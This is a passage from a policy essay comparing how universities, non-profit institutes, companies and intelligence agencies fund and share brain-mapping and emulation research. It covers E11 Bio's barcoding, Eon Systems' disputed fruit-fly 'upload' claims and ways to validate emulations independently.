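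Controlled access makes sense for some of the recordings, because each volunteer would spend about 140 hours in the scanners and such detailed data might identify someone even without a name. But Stanford doesn't need to wait five years before sharing any data. Releasing each round soon after finishing it would also let outside scientists suggest improvements to later rounds.

Other groups could use the data quickly. In March 2026 Meta released TRIBE v2, a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of MRI scans to predict how people's brains respond to pictures, sounds and language, as The Transmitter reported. Meta is also funding a separate "Digital Brain Project" at Columbia, Western University and the University of Glasgow. According to Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Grant from Meta for the Digital Brain Project* (2026), the project will use the same type of powerful MRI scanner to study vision.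 If both groups publish their recordings, each can test its models on people the other has scanned.

Russell Poldrack, one of the project's leaders, told Chan that the aim is to build a large artificial neural network. The team will adjust the network until it predicts the volunteers' behaviour and their scans. The project isn't brain emulation, because the network's artificial neurons won't correspond to particular cells. Even a very sharp MRI scan averages the activity of thousands of neurons.

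The team hopes to recover some of the lost detail with a model that has to match both types of scan and behaviour. It proposes that such a model will predict brain activity at a finer resolution than either scanner can record, perhaps as well as electrodes inside the brain could record it. This may work for patterns across small regions, but it is much less likely to reveal the wiring, because many arrangements of neurons could produce the same average signal. To test the idea, the researchers would need to compare the model's predictions with recordings from inside human brains, for example from patients who already have electrodes for epilepsy treatment.

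Stanford researchers and their collaborators modelled part of a mouse's brain. *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (Bai, 2025) compares the model to a flight simulator on which scientists could practise experiments. The Transmitter reported that the recordings covered about 135,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex, and that the model could predict responses in new mice and to new images. The model was still a simulation rather than an emulation, because it didn't reproduce the measured wiring.

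The name "digital twin", which The Transmitter used for the human project, is also questionable. Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, who led a review of the subject, thinks a digital twin of a brain must represent one particular person. It must also keep changing as new measurements of that person arrive, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. A model trained on about 100 people doesn't meet these requirements, though Stanford might later adapt it to individual patients.

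A funder who mainly wants better treatments may not mind if a model predicts brain activity without copying individual neurons. Daniel Yamins, another of the project's leaders, wants to know where doctors should intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one, and a good predictive model might help with that. But predicting what a brain does when someone watches a film is easier than predicting what it would do after an intervention. A model trained mostly on undisturbed brains could predict responses to a film accurately and still be wrong about the effects of an intervention.

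Neuroscientists disagree about whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps to explain it. Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated this question in *The Journal of Neuroscience*, along with whether an explanation needs a model of the body. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reported that several teams, including Stanford's, are investing tens of millions of dollars in predictive models.

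That debate began within days of Stanford's announcement, before the project had scanned its first volunteer, so academic criticism is working. The critics have less power than the Human Brain Project's critics had, because the donors don't have to answer to them and nobody outside knows the budget. They also have less to complain about, since a private gift doesn't use public research money. The donors could still pay for an independent review halfway through the five years and agree in advance to publish it.

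## Non-profit institutes in the lead

A non-profit institute can hire the engineers that universities struggle to keep, and it can give its results away because it has no shareholders to pay. It still needs funding, which in brain mapping often comes from a few wealthy donors.

### One goal and a fixed term

The founders of a focused research organisation choose one tool or dataset that many scientists need. They raise the money, hire a full-time team, work through agreed milestones over a fixed term, and release what they have built. *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* gives a typical budget of $50–100 million and a typical term of five to seven years. Convergent Research, a non-profit that supports such organisations, has invested $400 million in a dozen of them, an average of about $33 million each.

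E11 Bio's *Focused Research Organization* describes this kind of organization as suited to large engineering projects whose products industry can't immediately sell. Better tracing methods are a good example, because a professor gets little credit for maintaining them and a company would struggle to charge for them after giving them away.

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend these organisations, along with startups, because of the data they want next. For small animals, they want researchers to record brain activity, map wiring and identify molecules in the same individual. Such matched data would show which biological details a model needs. Laboratories tend to specialise in one of these tasks, so someone has to plan the whole sequence before the first recording. For mammals, they call for cheaper mapping and ways to infer neurons' behaviour from their structure.

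Zanichelli and colleagues add that the new organisations need reliable long-term funding, which is awkward for a body designed to close after seven years. Their advice also came from people close to the organisations it favours. Shiu works at Eon Systems, and the survey's acknowledgements include Andrew Payne, who runs E11 Bio. The advice may still be right, but a funder should look at what E11 has done.

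### How E11 Bio labels neurons

E11 Bio, in Alameda, California, was one of the first focused research organisations. It wants to make mapping a whole mouse brain affordable, and proofreading is the main obstacle. Human proofreading made up about 95 per cent of the cost of mapping the fly's brain, according to *Barcoding Brains*, Balwit's profile of E11.

E11 labels the neurons while the animal is alive. Its researchers designed 18 proteins and packed the gene for each into a harmless virus. They inject a mixture of the viruses into a mouse's brain, where several infect each neuron at random. The neuron fills with the proteins whose genes it received, and that combination is its barcode. With *n* proteins there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible barcodes, so 18 proteins allow 262,143. A mouse has far more neurons than that, but the software can still distinguish two neurons with the same barcode if they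 are far enough apart.

The researchers then slice the brain, swell the tissue to five times its size and stain it with antibodies that stick to particular proteins. They photograph it with a light microscope, wash the antibodies off and repeat the process until they have imaged all 18 proteins. Tracing software uses the barcodes to tell neighbouring neurons apart and to reconnect pieces of a neuron across gaps where tissue is damaged or missing.

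Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) reported in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* that the software could follow a labelled neuron about eight times further before making a mistake than it could in single-colour images of the same tissue. They did not compare it with electron microscopy. The sample was a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, or one fifty-thousandth of a mouse's brain, and only about half the cell bodies in it carried a barcode.

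Balwit reported that E11 nevertheless expects to map a whole mouse brain with its collaborators in five years for $100 million, compared with an earlier estimate of $10 billion. Balwit added that nobody yet knew how much labour the barcodes would save. Schons gave the same cost and timeline in his essay for Asimov Press, but his figure isn't an independent check because E11's barcodes are one of the three advances he said would make it possible.

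The need for an injection also makes the method less risky to publish than one that would work on any stored brain. Only living cells can make the proteins, so someone who obtained a preserved human brain couldn't barcode its neurons unless the donor had received the injection before death.

### What E11 releases and on what terms

E11 Bio has released its protocols, images, traced neurons, software and the plasmids (rings of DNA) that carry the barcode genes. Its *PRISM Technology* sets out different terms for each.

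| Item | Terms | What a company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Paper with the full methods | Creative Commons, non-commercial | Read it, but not republish it for profit |
| Images, traced neurons and the main software library | Creative Commons, share-alike | Use them commercially, if it credits E11 and shares any adapted version on the same terms |
| Plasmids | Non-commercial organisations only | Make its own or come to an arrangement with E11 |

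The restriction on plasmids may have come from Addgene, the non-profit repository that distributes them, rather than from E11. Addgene's deposit agreement limits distribution to academic and non-profit research. The share-alike condition applies only when someone passes on an adapted version, so an AI developer could use the data privately and publish nothing.

These Creative Commons licences don't give anyone the right to use a patented invention. E11 developed the method with laboratories at MIT, the Francis Crick Institute in London and a Max Planck institute in Germany, and research institutions often patent new techniques. A funder who wants anyone to be able to use the method should ask E11 and all three partners for a list of their patents and patent applications.

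E11 previewed the method in December 2024 (E11 Bio, 2024) and published the details about ten months later, an ordinary delay for scientists who want to publish first. It is harder to judge what E11's partners receive. Payne and colleagues invited early users to become "co-development partners" and said they were particularly interested in therapeutic and AI applications. Biocom's *A Journey of Discovery* mentions that E11 also works with for-profit companies. Outsiders can't tell from the public licences whether those companies see results before everyone else.

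E11's term is probably more than half over. Its parent organisation, Convergent Research, says E11 began in 2021, while E11 says it launched in 2022, so a term of five to seven years would end between 2026 and 2029. Convergent Research's profile, *E11 Bio*, gives no end date or plan for what happens afterwards.

Much of the work could survive if E11 closed, because Addgene holds the plasmids and Amazon's cloud service hosts the data. The staff's experience would be harder to keep, and new laboratories would still need help when a stain failed or the software stopped working on newer computers. E11 could hand this support to a university or a permanent institute, or its staff could start a company. A company would have the strongest reason to keep later improvements private, so the choice matters most to a donor who paid for an open tool.

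### Institutes that last

The Allen Institute and Janelia don't have to close after one project. Janelia started its programme to map the fly's brain in 2006, two decades before the male fly map came out. According to Balwit, the 2024 map of the female brain took more than ten years and cost over $40 million. A typical focused research organisation could have afforded that, but its term would have ended before it finished the map.

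Both institutes have a good record of publishing data. Janelia released its images of the female fly brain before most of the tracing was done, and its male fly map carries an open licence. The Allen Institute helped produce the public MICrONS map of mouse cortex. It also uses *BARseq2.5* (2025), a protocol for measuring gene activity in slices of brain, which anyone may reuse commercially if they credit its source. These releases are better evidence of openness than a general policy, because an institute that changes its mind can't recall them. However, they don't oblige either institute to publish future datasets.

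Permanent institutes also take outside money, which can change what they work on. In June 2026 the Allen Institute announced a $400 million programme to turn its brain maps into gene therapies. According to BioCentury's *Allen Institute launches atlas-to-therapy push in neurodegeneration* (2026), the institute is paying half. The Bezos family is giving $100 million, and the remaining $100 million comes from Amazon's cloud business, the NIH and the charity EverythingALS. Drug developers usually want patents before they pay for clinical trials, so the institute may keep its maps open while it or its partners restrict the therapies.

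Government grants are easier to examine than private donations, since a private donor can fund the same kind of work without publishing the amount, duration or aims. HigherGov's *Brain Connects*, an entry in a database of US federal awards, describes an NIH grant to the Allen Institute for mapping expanded brain tissue with light microscopes. The public entry summarizes the grant's three aims and shows that it has grown from $1.9 million to $4.3 million and runs until May 2028.

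### An institute that owns companies

In The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, a former MICrONS manager called the Allen Institute and Janelia valuable but too narrow. The former manager argued that the fly map depended on luck, because Janelia happened to photograph the brain, an American intelligence agency happened to pay for better mapping tools, and the NIH happened to support the analysis.

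The proposed remedy is a private institute with at least $1 billion and hundreds of researchers at several sites. It would have permanent staff and would pay outside teams, including focused research organisations, to build tools and collect data. Its managers would judge scientists by their impact instead of counting papers. An internal incubator would turn promising results into companies, and the institute would keep a share of each. The former manager cites the companies that MICrONS researchers founded as evidence that this could work, and expects the institute to support itself within ten years.

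Three funders could add to the fly map without a common plan because each group could use what the others had produced. One large institute would depend less on luck, but if it did not share its tools, nobody outside could make the next unplanned contribution.

Spin-off companies would give a non-profit institute a reason to keep some of its work confidential. Suppose the institute develops tracing software that is much better than any alternative. It can publish the software or license it exclusively to a new company in which it owns shares. Publication would help every laboratory but would make the shares worth less. The pressure would grow over time. If the institute spent its first $1 billion evenly over ten years, it would then need about $100 million a year from its companies to continue at the same size.

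Judging scientists by impact could add to the problem. A university researcher whose method stays secret loses a publication and perhaps a promotion, whereas the proposed institute might promote the same researcher for a tool that only colleagues and a spin-off company could use.

The plan is especially worrying for people who fear that brain research will speed up AI. It predicts that the institute could map the circuits behind decision-making in several species within five years, then use what it learned to build language models that reason better. A delay and an independent review make most sense for these results. But an institute that planned to fund itself from its companies' profits would want to commercialise the results quickly, so an AI business could have them while outside safety researchers did not.

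An incubator can still keep some of its work open. A company can make money by running an open tool for customers who don't want to maintain it themselves, and it may keep the software working long after a grant would have ended. The institute could publish its brain maps and let the companies sell microscopes. But whoever decides what to publish shouldn't also be responsible for the value of the shares.

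### Small grants and large promises

Other non-profits in the field work on a far smaller scale. In May 2023, the Foresight Institute, founded in 1987 to support ambitious technologies, gathered about thirty researchers in Oxfordshire to ask whether faster progress on emulation could make AI safer. They formed groups, drew up projects and voted for the best, and the winners received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, according to the institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023).

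Those sums pay for proposals, not experiments. The first prize went towards a meeting to write a survey of brain-imaging methods. The second paid for planning an attempt to emulate a very simple set of neurons and check whether a memory had survived. The winning group estimated that the experiment would cost at least $550,000, or 275 times its prize. Another group wanted about $10 million to film a mouse throughout its life, train a model on the recordings and compare the model with a scan of the mouse's brain.

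The workshop participants thought emulation struggled to get funding for several reasons. Funders prefer short-term scientific goals, and universities often sideline risky work. Emulation crosses several disciplines and is closer to a very expensive engineering project than to ordinary research. Many neuroscientists regard it as science fiction, and the participants blamed the Human Brain Project for damaging its credibility. They concluded that a serious attempt would probably need a fairly large organisation with shared goals. Todd Huffman, who co-founded E11, took part, so the workshop and the 2025 survey drew on some of the same people.

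Foresight put the talks online and published the groups' budgets, which lets other funders support an idea that didn't win. But it thanks its "generous sponsors" in the report's opening summary without naming them.

The Carboncopies Foundation, an American charity with nearly 100 team members, promotes whole brain emulation directly. In *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity*, Wong (2024) promised on its behalf that emulation's early stages would be "open-source and very tightly watched over by the smartest people in the field". He also argued that anyone who sped up their digital brain to cause destruction would attract attention by using so much electricity and acquiring so much computing hardware.

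Wong doesn't explain who would enforce the promise. Carboncopies can publish its own code, but it has no power over a company or an army that prefers secrecy. Carboncopies (2025) itself welcomed several private ventures in this area, including Eon Systems, in its December newsletter. Large electricity bills might expose someone who was already running an emulation at great speed, but they wouldn't expose a laboratory quietly preparing its first.

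The foundation's technical work could do more for openness than this assurance does. The foundation is developing the Brain Emulation Challenge, which uses computer-generated brains whose every connection is known. Researchers receive the kind of data that a scan would produce, try to reconstruct the brain, and learn exactly where they went wrong. This lets outsiders test a method even though nobody has a validated model of a real brain. A method could still do well on artificial brains and fail on real tissue, which contains things the designers didn't think to include.

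Carboncopies and the Brain Preservation Foundation also run a prize for reading memories from brain structure. In November 2025 they gave $25,000 to the first author of each of four papers, and they offer $100,000 to the first team to decode a non-trivial memory from a static map of connections. A prize for published work suits an open funder with little money, because the winners have already released their findings. But it can't pay for a microscope in advance, so it mostly rewards scientists who have other funding.

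### Donors nobody can vote out

A few donors can strongly influence such a small field. A focused research organisation that spends $10 million a year can employ 50 people at $200,000 each, including equipment. That is at least a tenth of those who work directly on brain emulation. Whoever chooses the organisation's goal therefore helps decide what much of the field works on, and other scientists may move to the topics that attract funding.

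Voters can't remove these donors, and users can't withhold payment because the product is free. As with Stanford's donors, scientists can criticise the choice of goal but can't make these donors respond. An endowment frees trustees from having to please a living donor, but it leaves outsiders with even less power over them.

The same independence lets donors support work that governments and companies avoid. A politician facing an election might not have paid for twenty years of fly research, and most of the obstacles that Foresight's participants described apply to public funding. This independence is most valuable while the work produces maps and tools, but it would be much harder to defend if donors could decide who controls a working human emulation.

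Disclosure helps outsiders notice when a donor's interests might influence what an institute studies or withholds. Convergent Research's *Focused Research Organization Portfolio* lists four supporters of E11: Eric and Wendy Schmidt, the Hearst Foundations, James Fickel, and the Riley and Susan Bechtel Foundation. It doesn't list how much each gave, and without the amounts, outsiders can't tell whether E11 could afford to refuse any of them. They also can't tell from the names what the donors hope to get. Convergent Research lists new therapies, brain-inspired AI and AI safety among E11's aims, and a donor might care about only one of these.

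American law requires a public charity to publish an annual return showing its income, its spending and what it pays its leaders, but the charity may remove donors' names from the public copy. Private foundations must list the grants they make, so a reader can sometimes find a gift in the foundation's list. A donor who wants to prevent this can give through a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity, and only that charity's name will appear.

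An anonymous donation does little harm when it pays for a map of a fly's brain that everyone can download. It is more dangerous when the institute can delay results or share them with partners first, because the donor might own part of a company that would benefit. The institute's board could keep the donor's name private but publicly disclose whether the donor has a financial interest in AI or brain emulation, and whether the gift includes early access to results.

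## Companies in the lead

A company can raise more money than most donors give, and only its owners have to approve its plans. The owners expect to profit from what it learns, which affects what it publishes and how it describes its results. The clearest example in brain emulation is from March 2026, when Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly.

### Why companies keep some results and publish others

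Suppose a company builds a microscope that images brain tissue at a tenth of the usual cost. If it publishes the design, rivals can copy the machine, and investors will value the company less. A patent would stop rivals from selling copies, but in most countries inventors lose the right to one if they describe the invention publicly before applying, though American law gives them a year after disclosure to apply. The company's scientists therefore have to keep the design secret until its lawyers have filed the application. Patent offices usually publish applications after 18 months, so outsiders eventually learn how the machine works, even if they aren't allowed to build it.

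A trade secret can last much longer. Tracing software is easy to keep secret, because customers can send their images to the company's servers and receive the traced neurons without seeing the code.

Companies also want to be first, but a startup can claim priority by posting a video, whereas a university scientist has to publish evidence to get credit for a discovery. If investors and recruits believe the video, the startup has most of what it wanted before anyone examines the method.

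Companies still have good commercial reasons to publish. Publishing makes it easier to recruit scientists, as Bostrom pointed out for AI. Outsiders who use a company's software will report its faults for free. An investor who knows little neuroscience may trust a result more once independent scientists have reviewed it. These reasons apply best to things the company doesn't plan to sell. A microscope maker gains when everyone has free tracing software, because more laboratories will want images to trace.

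### How Eon built its fly

Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video on X in early March. It showed a virtual fly walking towards slices of banana, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating, while a brain-shaped cloud of dots flickered beside it. On 8 March Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026).

Two days later the engineers explained in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) that they had built the system by joining parts other scientists had already published. The wiring came from FlyWire, the map that Princeton and its volunteers had proofread. The equations came from the Berkeley model that Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*.

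Every neuron in that model follows the same two equations, where *v* is the neuron's voltage, *u* is the signal it is receiving and *V* is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts:

d*v*/d*t* = (*u* − (*v* − *V*)) / 20

d*u*/d*t* = −*u* / 5

Time is in milliseconds. When a neuron fires, it raises *u* by 0.275 millivolts per synapse in each neuron it excites, and lowers *u* by the same amount in each neuron it inhibits. The signal fades within milliseconds, and the voltage leaks back towards rest. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets to −52. With these numbers, a neuron at rest fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses act on it at once, or if fewer act repeatedly in quick succession. Shiu and colleagues tuned only the 0.275 millivolts and took the other values from earlier research on flies.

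Eon linked this brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. When the virtual fly's leg touches sugar, the program activates the brain model's sugar-sensing neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds. The program reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Two control steering, one controls forward speed, and others start grooming, while a motor neuron in the brain controls feeding. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, its sensory input changes, and the cycle repeats.

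Separate controllers, rather than the brain model, turn a command such as "forward" into coordinated movements of the six legs. Researchers had trained these controllers to imitate real flies. According to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a critique on the blog Preserving Hope, a real fly does this with about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, and Eon simulated none of them. A real fly also has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord.

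Eon's engineers were open about most of this. They wrote that they had chosen the links between brain and body by hand, and that activity in the visual system was "decorative" because it hardly affected what the fly did. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the flickering display in the video showed this activity. So viewers who thought they were watching the fly make decisions were mostly watching neurons that had little to do with its behavior.

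### What neuroscientists objected to

The critics mostly accepted the engineering but rejected the word "uploaded". The Preserving Hope critique points out that the whole brain model could be replaced by a short script that tells the body to groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would look much the same, because the body's controllers produce the skilled movement. Carboncopies adds that these controllers smooth out bad signals, so the body could walk well even if the brain model were badly wrong.

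Scientists interviewed for The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) wanted more evidence. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal said the engineers' post came late and still didn't allow others to validate the claims. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, wanted Eon to compare the simulated fly's behaviour with real data. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon said Eon was "not even close" to capturing the brain, because its model lacked neurotransmitters and the strengths of connections. This criticism was only partly fair, because Shiu and colleagues had used software to predict each neuron's transmitter and had estimated connection strength from the number of synapses, although they hadn't measured either in living flies.

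Andregg stood by his claim and told The Verge that uploading comes in degrees. The Preserving Hope critique argues that if a partial upload counts, the 2024 model was already one before Eon gave it a body. Philip Shiu, now at Eon, was more cautious than his chief executive. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he agreed that Eon's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

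Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington raised an objection by simulating a worm's 302 neurons and connecting them to a simulated fly body. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, rewarding it for imitating a real fly, and the fly body walked. A worm has no legs, so a walking fly body is poor evidence that the brain controlling it is a fly's.

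Reviewers pointed out weaknesses in Brunton's experiment, *The digital sphinx*. Worms crawl rhythmically, so the worm's wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm. The reviewers also asked the team to repeat the experiment with the worm's connections shuffled, and with a random network in place of the worm. The team also didn't copy Eon's method exactly, partly because Eon hadn't published enough detail. The Transmitter reported that Eon had used the same kind of reward-based training as Brunton's team, but Eon's engineers described links chosen by hand and controllers trained by imitation. The objection applies either way, because both methods leave the difficult part of walking to software outside the brain model.

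Carboncopies worries that the damage from exaggeration will spread beyond Eon. Serious laboratories have only recently taken up emulation, and investors or agencies who feel misled might stop funding the whole field. The Human Brain Project's promises seem to have had some of this effect already.

### The 91 and 95 per cent figures

Andregg said the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy". Wissner-Gross wrote in *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* that the 2024 model had predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy, and Futurism repeated this. Neither figure measures how accurately the fly in the video behaves.

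The 91 per cent figure comes from the 2024 paper. Shiu and colleagues used their model to make 164 testable predictions, such as which neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. Experiments on real flies agreed with 91 per cent of them.

The 95 per cent may come from the paper's largest experiment, though this is less certain. The researchers activated 106 types of neuron with light, one type at a time, and checked whether the fly extended its proboscis, the tube it eats with.

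| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis stayed still |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But only 14 types made the proboscis extend, so predicting "no extension" every time would have been right for 87 per cent. The model correctly predicted extension for 10 of those 14. Shiu and colleagues reported that its accuracy on predictions outside this experiment was 84 per cent.

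That is impressive for a model with one tuned number, and much of the result is due to the wiring. When the researchers activated the model's sugar neurons, the motor neuron for feeding fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 runs.

Eon's marketing changed the meaning of the 91 per cent figure. An apparent draft of Eon Systems' website describes it as a match to the fly's "neural responses", though the largest experiment measured movements of the mouthparts. The same page advertises "No hand-coded behaviors" and no machine learning, which is hard to reconcile with the engineers' account of hand-chosen links and trained controllers. Andregg also applied the figure, which came from a careful study of feeding and grooming, to a walking virtual fly whose accuracy nobody had measured. An investor who read only his announcement could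 easily have thought that the virtual fly behaved like a real one nine times out of ten.

Eon published no paper, preprint or code with its claims, as one reviewer of *The digital sphinx* noted. It doesn't appear to have since released the code that links its brain model to the body. The critics think most of the behaviour comes from that code. Withholding it is odd, because if they are wrong, publishing it would be the quickest way to show that.

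### What an outside check needs

An outside examiner can start by checking the model's contents against the minimal brain emulation that Zanichelli and colleagues proposed. Eon's fly would do well on wiring, since it uses a measured connectome, and it has enough of the brain's neurons to pass their 90 per cent threshold for "whole". It would do badly on cell types, because every neuron has the same electrical properties. It would fail on learning, because it can't form long-term memories, as Andregg acknowledged. By this measure Eon has a simplified model of nearly a whole brain, which is a real achievement but considerably less than an upload.

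The examiner also needs recordings that the modellers have never seen. A laboratory could record neurons in flies that are walking, grooming or resting, and tell the company only what the flies sensed. The company would return the neural activity its model predicts, which the laboratory would compare with the recordings. The test should include resting flies because, as Carboncopies argues, an emulation should match the brain even when the animal isn't performing a task.

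A raw score would mean little without something to compare it with. Suppose the model's predictions match the recordings with a score of *m*. A control, such as the same model with shuffled connections, scores *c*, and recordings from a second real fly score *r*. A fairer measure is

(*m* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*).

This score is 0 for a model that does no better than its control and 1 for a model that predicts a fly as well as another fly does. If *m* is 0.5, *c* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.8, the score is 0.25, though 0.5 might have looked respectable in an announcement.

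The right control depends on the claim. For Eon's video, the obvious controls are a random network and the three-rule script. If viewers can't tell a fly driven by the script from one driven by the connectome, the video isn't evidence about the connectome.

The hardest test, and the one closest to the definition of emulation, is to disturb the brain deliberately. A model can learn that two neurons are usually active together without representing which one drives the other. If an experimenter switches one off, only a model with the right causes will predict what happens to the other.

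Shiu and colleagues had already shown how to test a model's predictions in living flies. Scientists thought that one group of taste neurons, which responds to low levels of salt, attracted flies. The model predicted that activating these neurons would instead discourage feeding, except when the sugar was very strong. The researchers activated the neurons in living flies and confirmed both predictions. But the model failed to capture cases where a real brain works by releasing one neuron from another's inhibition, because the model's neurons are silent at rest and inhibiting a resting neuron changes nothing.

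Anyone who claims to have uploaded a particular animal must also show that the model retains what that animal learned. An experimenter could train one fly to avoid a smell, map its brain and check whether the model avoids the smell too. This test wouldn't work on Eon's fly model, because it combines data from several animals and nobody knows what any of them had learned.

A company can allow nearly all of this without revealing trade secrets, because it can return predictions without sharing its code. Shuffled controls are harder because they require changing the model itself, so an independent examiner may need to work on the company's premises. But a company that wants to protect its software has no good reason to refuse a test on recordings it hasn't seen.

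Eon's engineers said in March that they were drafting their own framework for measuring the fidelity of emulations and would ask others to comment. The framework could be useful, since the engineers know where such models fail. A funder should still have someone else choose the final test, because a company that designs its own test will include what it does well.

### What Google publishes and keeps

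Google Research, by contrast, helped produce the public maps of the male fly and the human fragment. It has also released code for flood-filling networks, its method of tracing neurons, and for Neuroglancer, a program for viewing brain images in a web browser. Outsiders can therefore check its work or build on it without Google's permission. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that developers can modify, damage or rewire the fly network and compare it with artificial designs.

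Google can give brain maps away because it makes its money mainly from advertising and renting out computers, and a free fly connectome threatens neither business. The connectome might even bring in customers, since large brain datasets need a lot of storage. Eon, by contrast, has to persuade investors that brain emulation itself will be worth money.

Google's remaining advantage is mostly its computers and its engineers, who know how to run the tracing software on enormous datasets. Publishing the code doesn't transfer either, so a small laboratory can download the same program and still be unable to trace a mouse brain with it.

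How much this matters depends on which part of the data someone needs. The finished wiring diagram of a fly is small enough for a home computer, as the video game experiments showed. The images behind a mouse connectome would need far more storage. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a common list price for cloud storage, an exabyte costs $20 million a month before any processing. Compression and cheaper archives would lower that considerably, but even then only a few organisations could retrace a mouse's brain from the original images to check whether Google, or anyone else, had traced it correctly. A funder who wants outsiders to be able to check a large map should budget for their storage and computing as well as for the map.

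Google also develops AI, and its engineers could apply whatever they learn about brains to its products without telling anyone. There is no public evidence that the fly map has helped them do this, and outsiders would struggle to find any. Google doesn't need a donor's grant, so donors have little power to make it agree to conditions. Like the Allen Institute and Janelia, it is free to withhold its next dataset.

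### Who decides whether an emulation is conscious

The philosophers Bradley and Saad imagine a firm called OpenMind, which has commercial reasons to dismiss the idea that its emulations are conscious. If the emulations could suffer, the firm might have to let them rest, ask for their consent or stop deleting them, all of which would cost money. The firm could pay consultants who doubt machine consciousness and decline to fund research that might prove them wrong. Its staff might come to sincerely believe the convenient view that the emulations are not conscious.

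A thought experiment like this can show that serious mistreatment doesn't require cruel people. It can also test readers' principles, since anyone who thinks OpenMind shouldn't judge whether its own emulations are conscious needs a reason to trust a real company with that decision. But it can't show how often companies would behave like OpenMind, because the firm's motives are invented. Nor can it show whether emulations would be conscious, or whether universities would treat them better. A professor whose career depends on experiments with an emulation also has a motive to dismiss its suffering.

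In the one real case so far, Andregg told The Verge that he and his collaborators think their fly is "conscious in a limited sense", and he had written earlier that Eon was trying to give it a rich environment. He may well mean it. But Eon was showing a demonstration, and a conscious fly is far more exciting than an unconscious one. A company that sold the labour of emulated workers would have an interest in denying that they were conscious. Commercial pressure can therefore lead companies to claim or deny consciousness falsely, so a funder shouldn't give much weight to a company's opinion either way.

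Eon's case is too small to show how companies would treat a human emulation. The fly's neurons are identical and can't learn, so little is at stake if Andregg is wrong. Much more would be at stake if OpenMind were wrong, particularly if it ran thousands of copies.

### What companies do better

Companies can move quickly. A startup can hire an engineer this week and change its plan next week, whereas a university laboratory may wait most of a year for a grant. Eon describes its approach as an engineering sprint, and it assembled its fly within about 18 months of the 2024 brain model's publication. Academics can also combine published models quickly, though, which weakens this example. Brunton's team started its worm-brained fly in December and had it walking by March.

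Scanning brains probably suits a company. According to what appears to be a draft of its website, Eon has imaged 1.81 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in fine detail and can image another cubic millimetre each month, at a hundredth of the cost of existing methods. A mouse's brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so scanning a whole one at that speed would take more than 40 years. The Verge reported that Eon wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years. That target looks very optimistic, because Eon would have to scan about 20 times faster and would still have to trace and model the neurons. But a company can use investors' money to buy 20 times as many microscopes, without having to persuade several university departments to share a budget.

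Capital matters more as brains get larger. Even the optimistic estimate for mapping a mouse brain is $100 million, at the top of the usual range for a focused research organisation. Investors can supply several times that if they expect a profitable product along the way, but they may want one fairly soon. The purposes Andregg lists for emulation include treating disease, uploading people and discovering the brain's "intelligence algorithms". The last is the most likely to make money before a human emulation exists, so a funder who worries about learning rules reaching AI developers should take it seriously.

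Investors also tolerate failure better than governments. They expect many startups to fail and hope that a few will cover the losses, so they can support a method with a one-in-ten chance of working. If it fails, they can close the company, whereas the European Commission kept its flagship going after the science had disappointed. But a failed company rarely has anyone left to publish what went wrong. Its data may go to whoever buys its assets, or disappear when nobody pays for the servers, and the next team may repeat the same mistake.

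A company is therefore easiest to trust with work that the buyer can inspect. A funder can check whether brain images are sharp, whether a microscope meets its specifications and whether tracing software makes fewer mistakes on tissue that people have already proofread. If Eon sold scans at a hundredth of the usual price, its customers would soon know whether they were good, regardless of what Andregg said about them on X. Claims that a model faithfully reproduces an animal, or that it does or doesn't feel anything, are much harder to check, and the company making them usually has money at stake.

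## Military and intelligence agencies in the lead

Military and intelligence agencies sometimes fund research whose results are public. Anyone can download the largest map that shows both the wiring and the activity of a piece of mammal brain. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which pays for risky research on behalf of the American intelligence services, funded that map.

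### How an intelligence agency paid for an open map

IARPA ran the Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) programme in the hope of learning from the brain how to make software that recognises patterns as well as human analysts do. Its first manager, Jacob Vogelstein, explained in Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* that analysts may have only one picture, or one example of a cyberattack, and need software that can generalise from it.

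Vogelstein's call for proposals, *New funding opportunity*, laid out five years of work in three phases. Each phase would end with a harder test of the teams' software than the last, from judging whether two things are similar to recognising an object despite changes. Applicants didn't have to be American.

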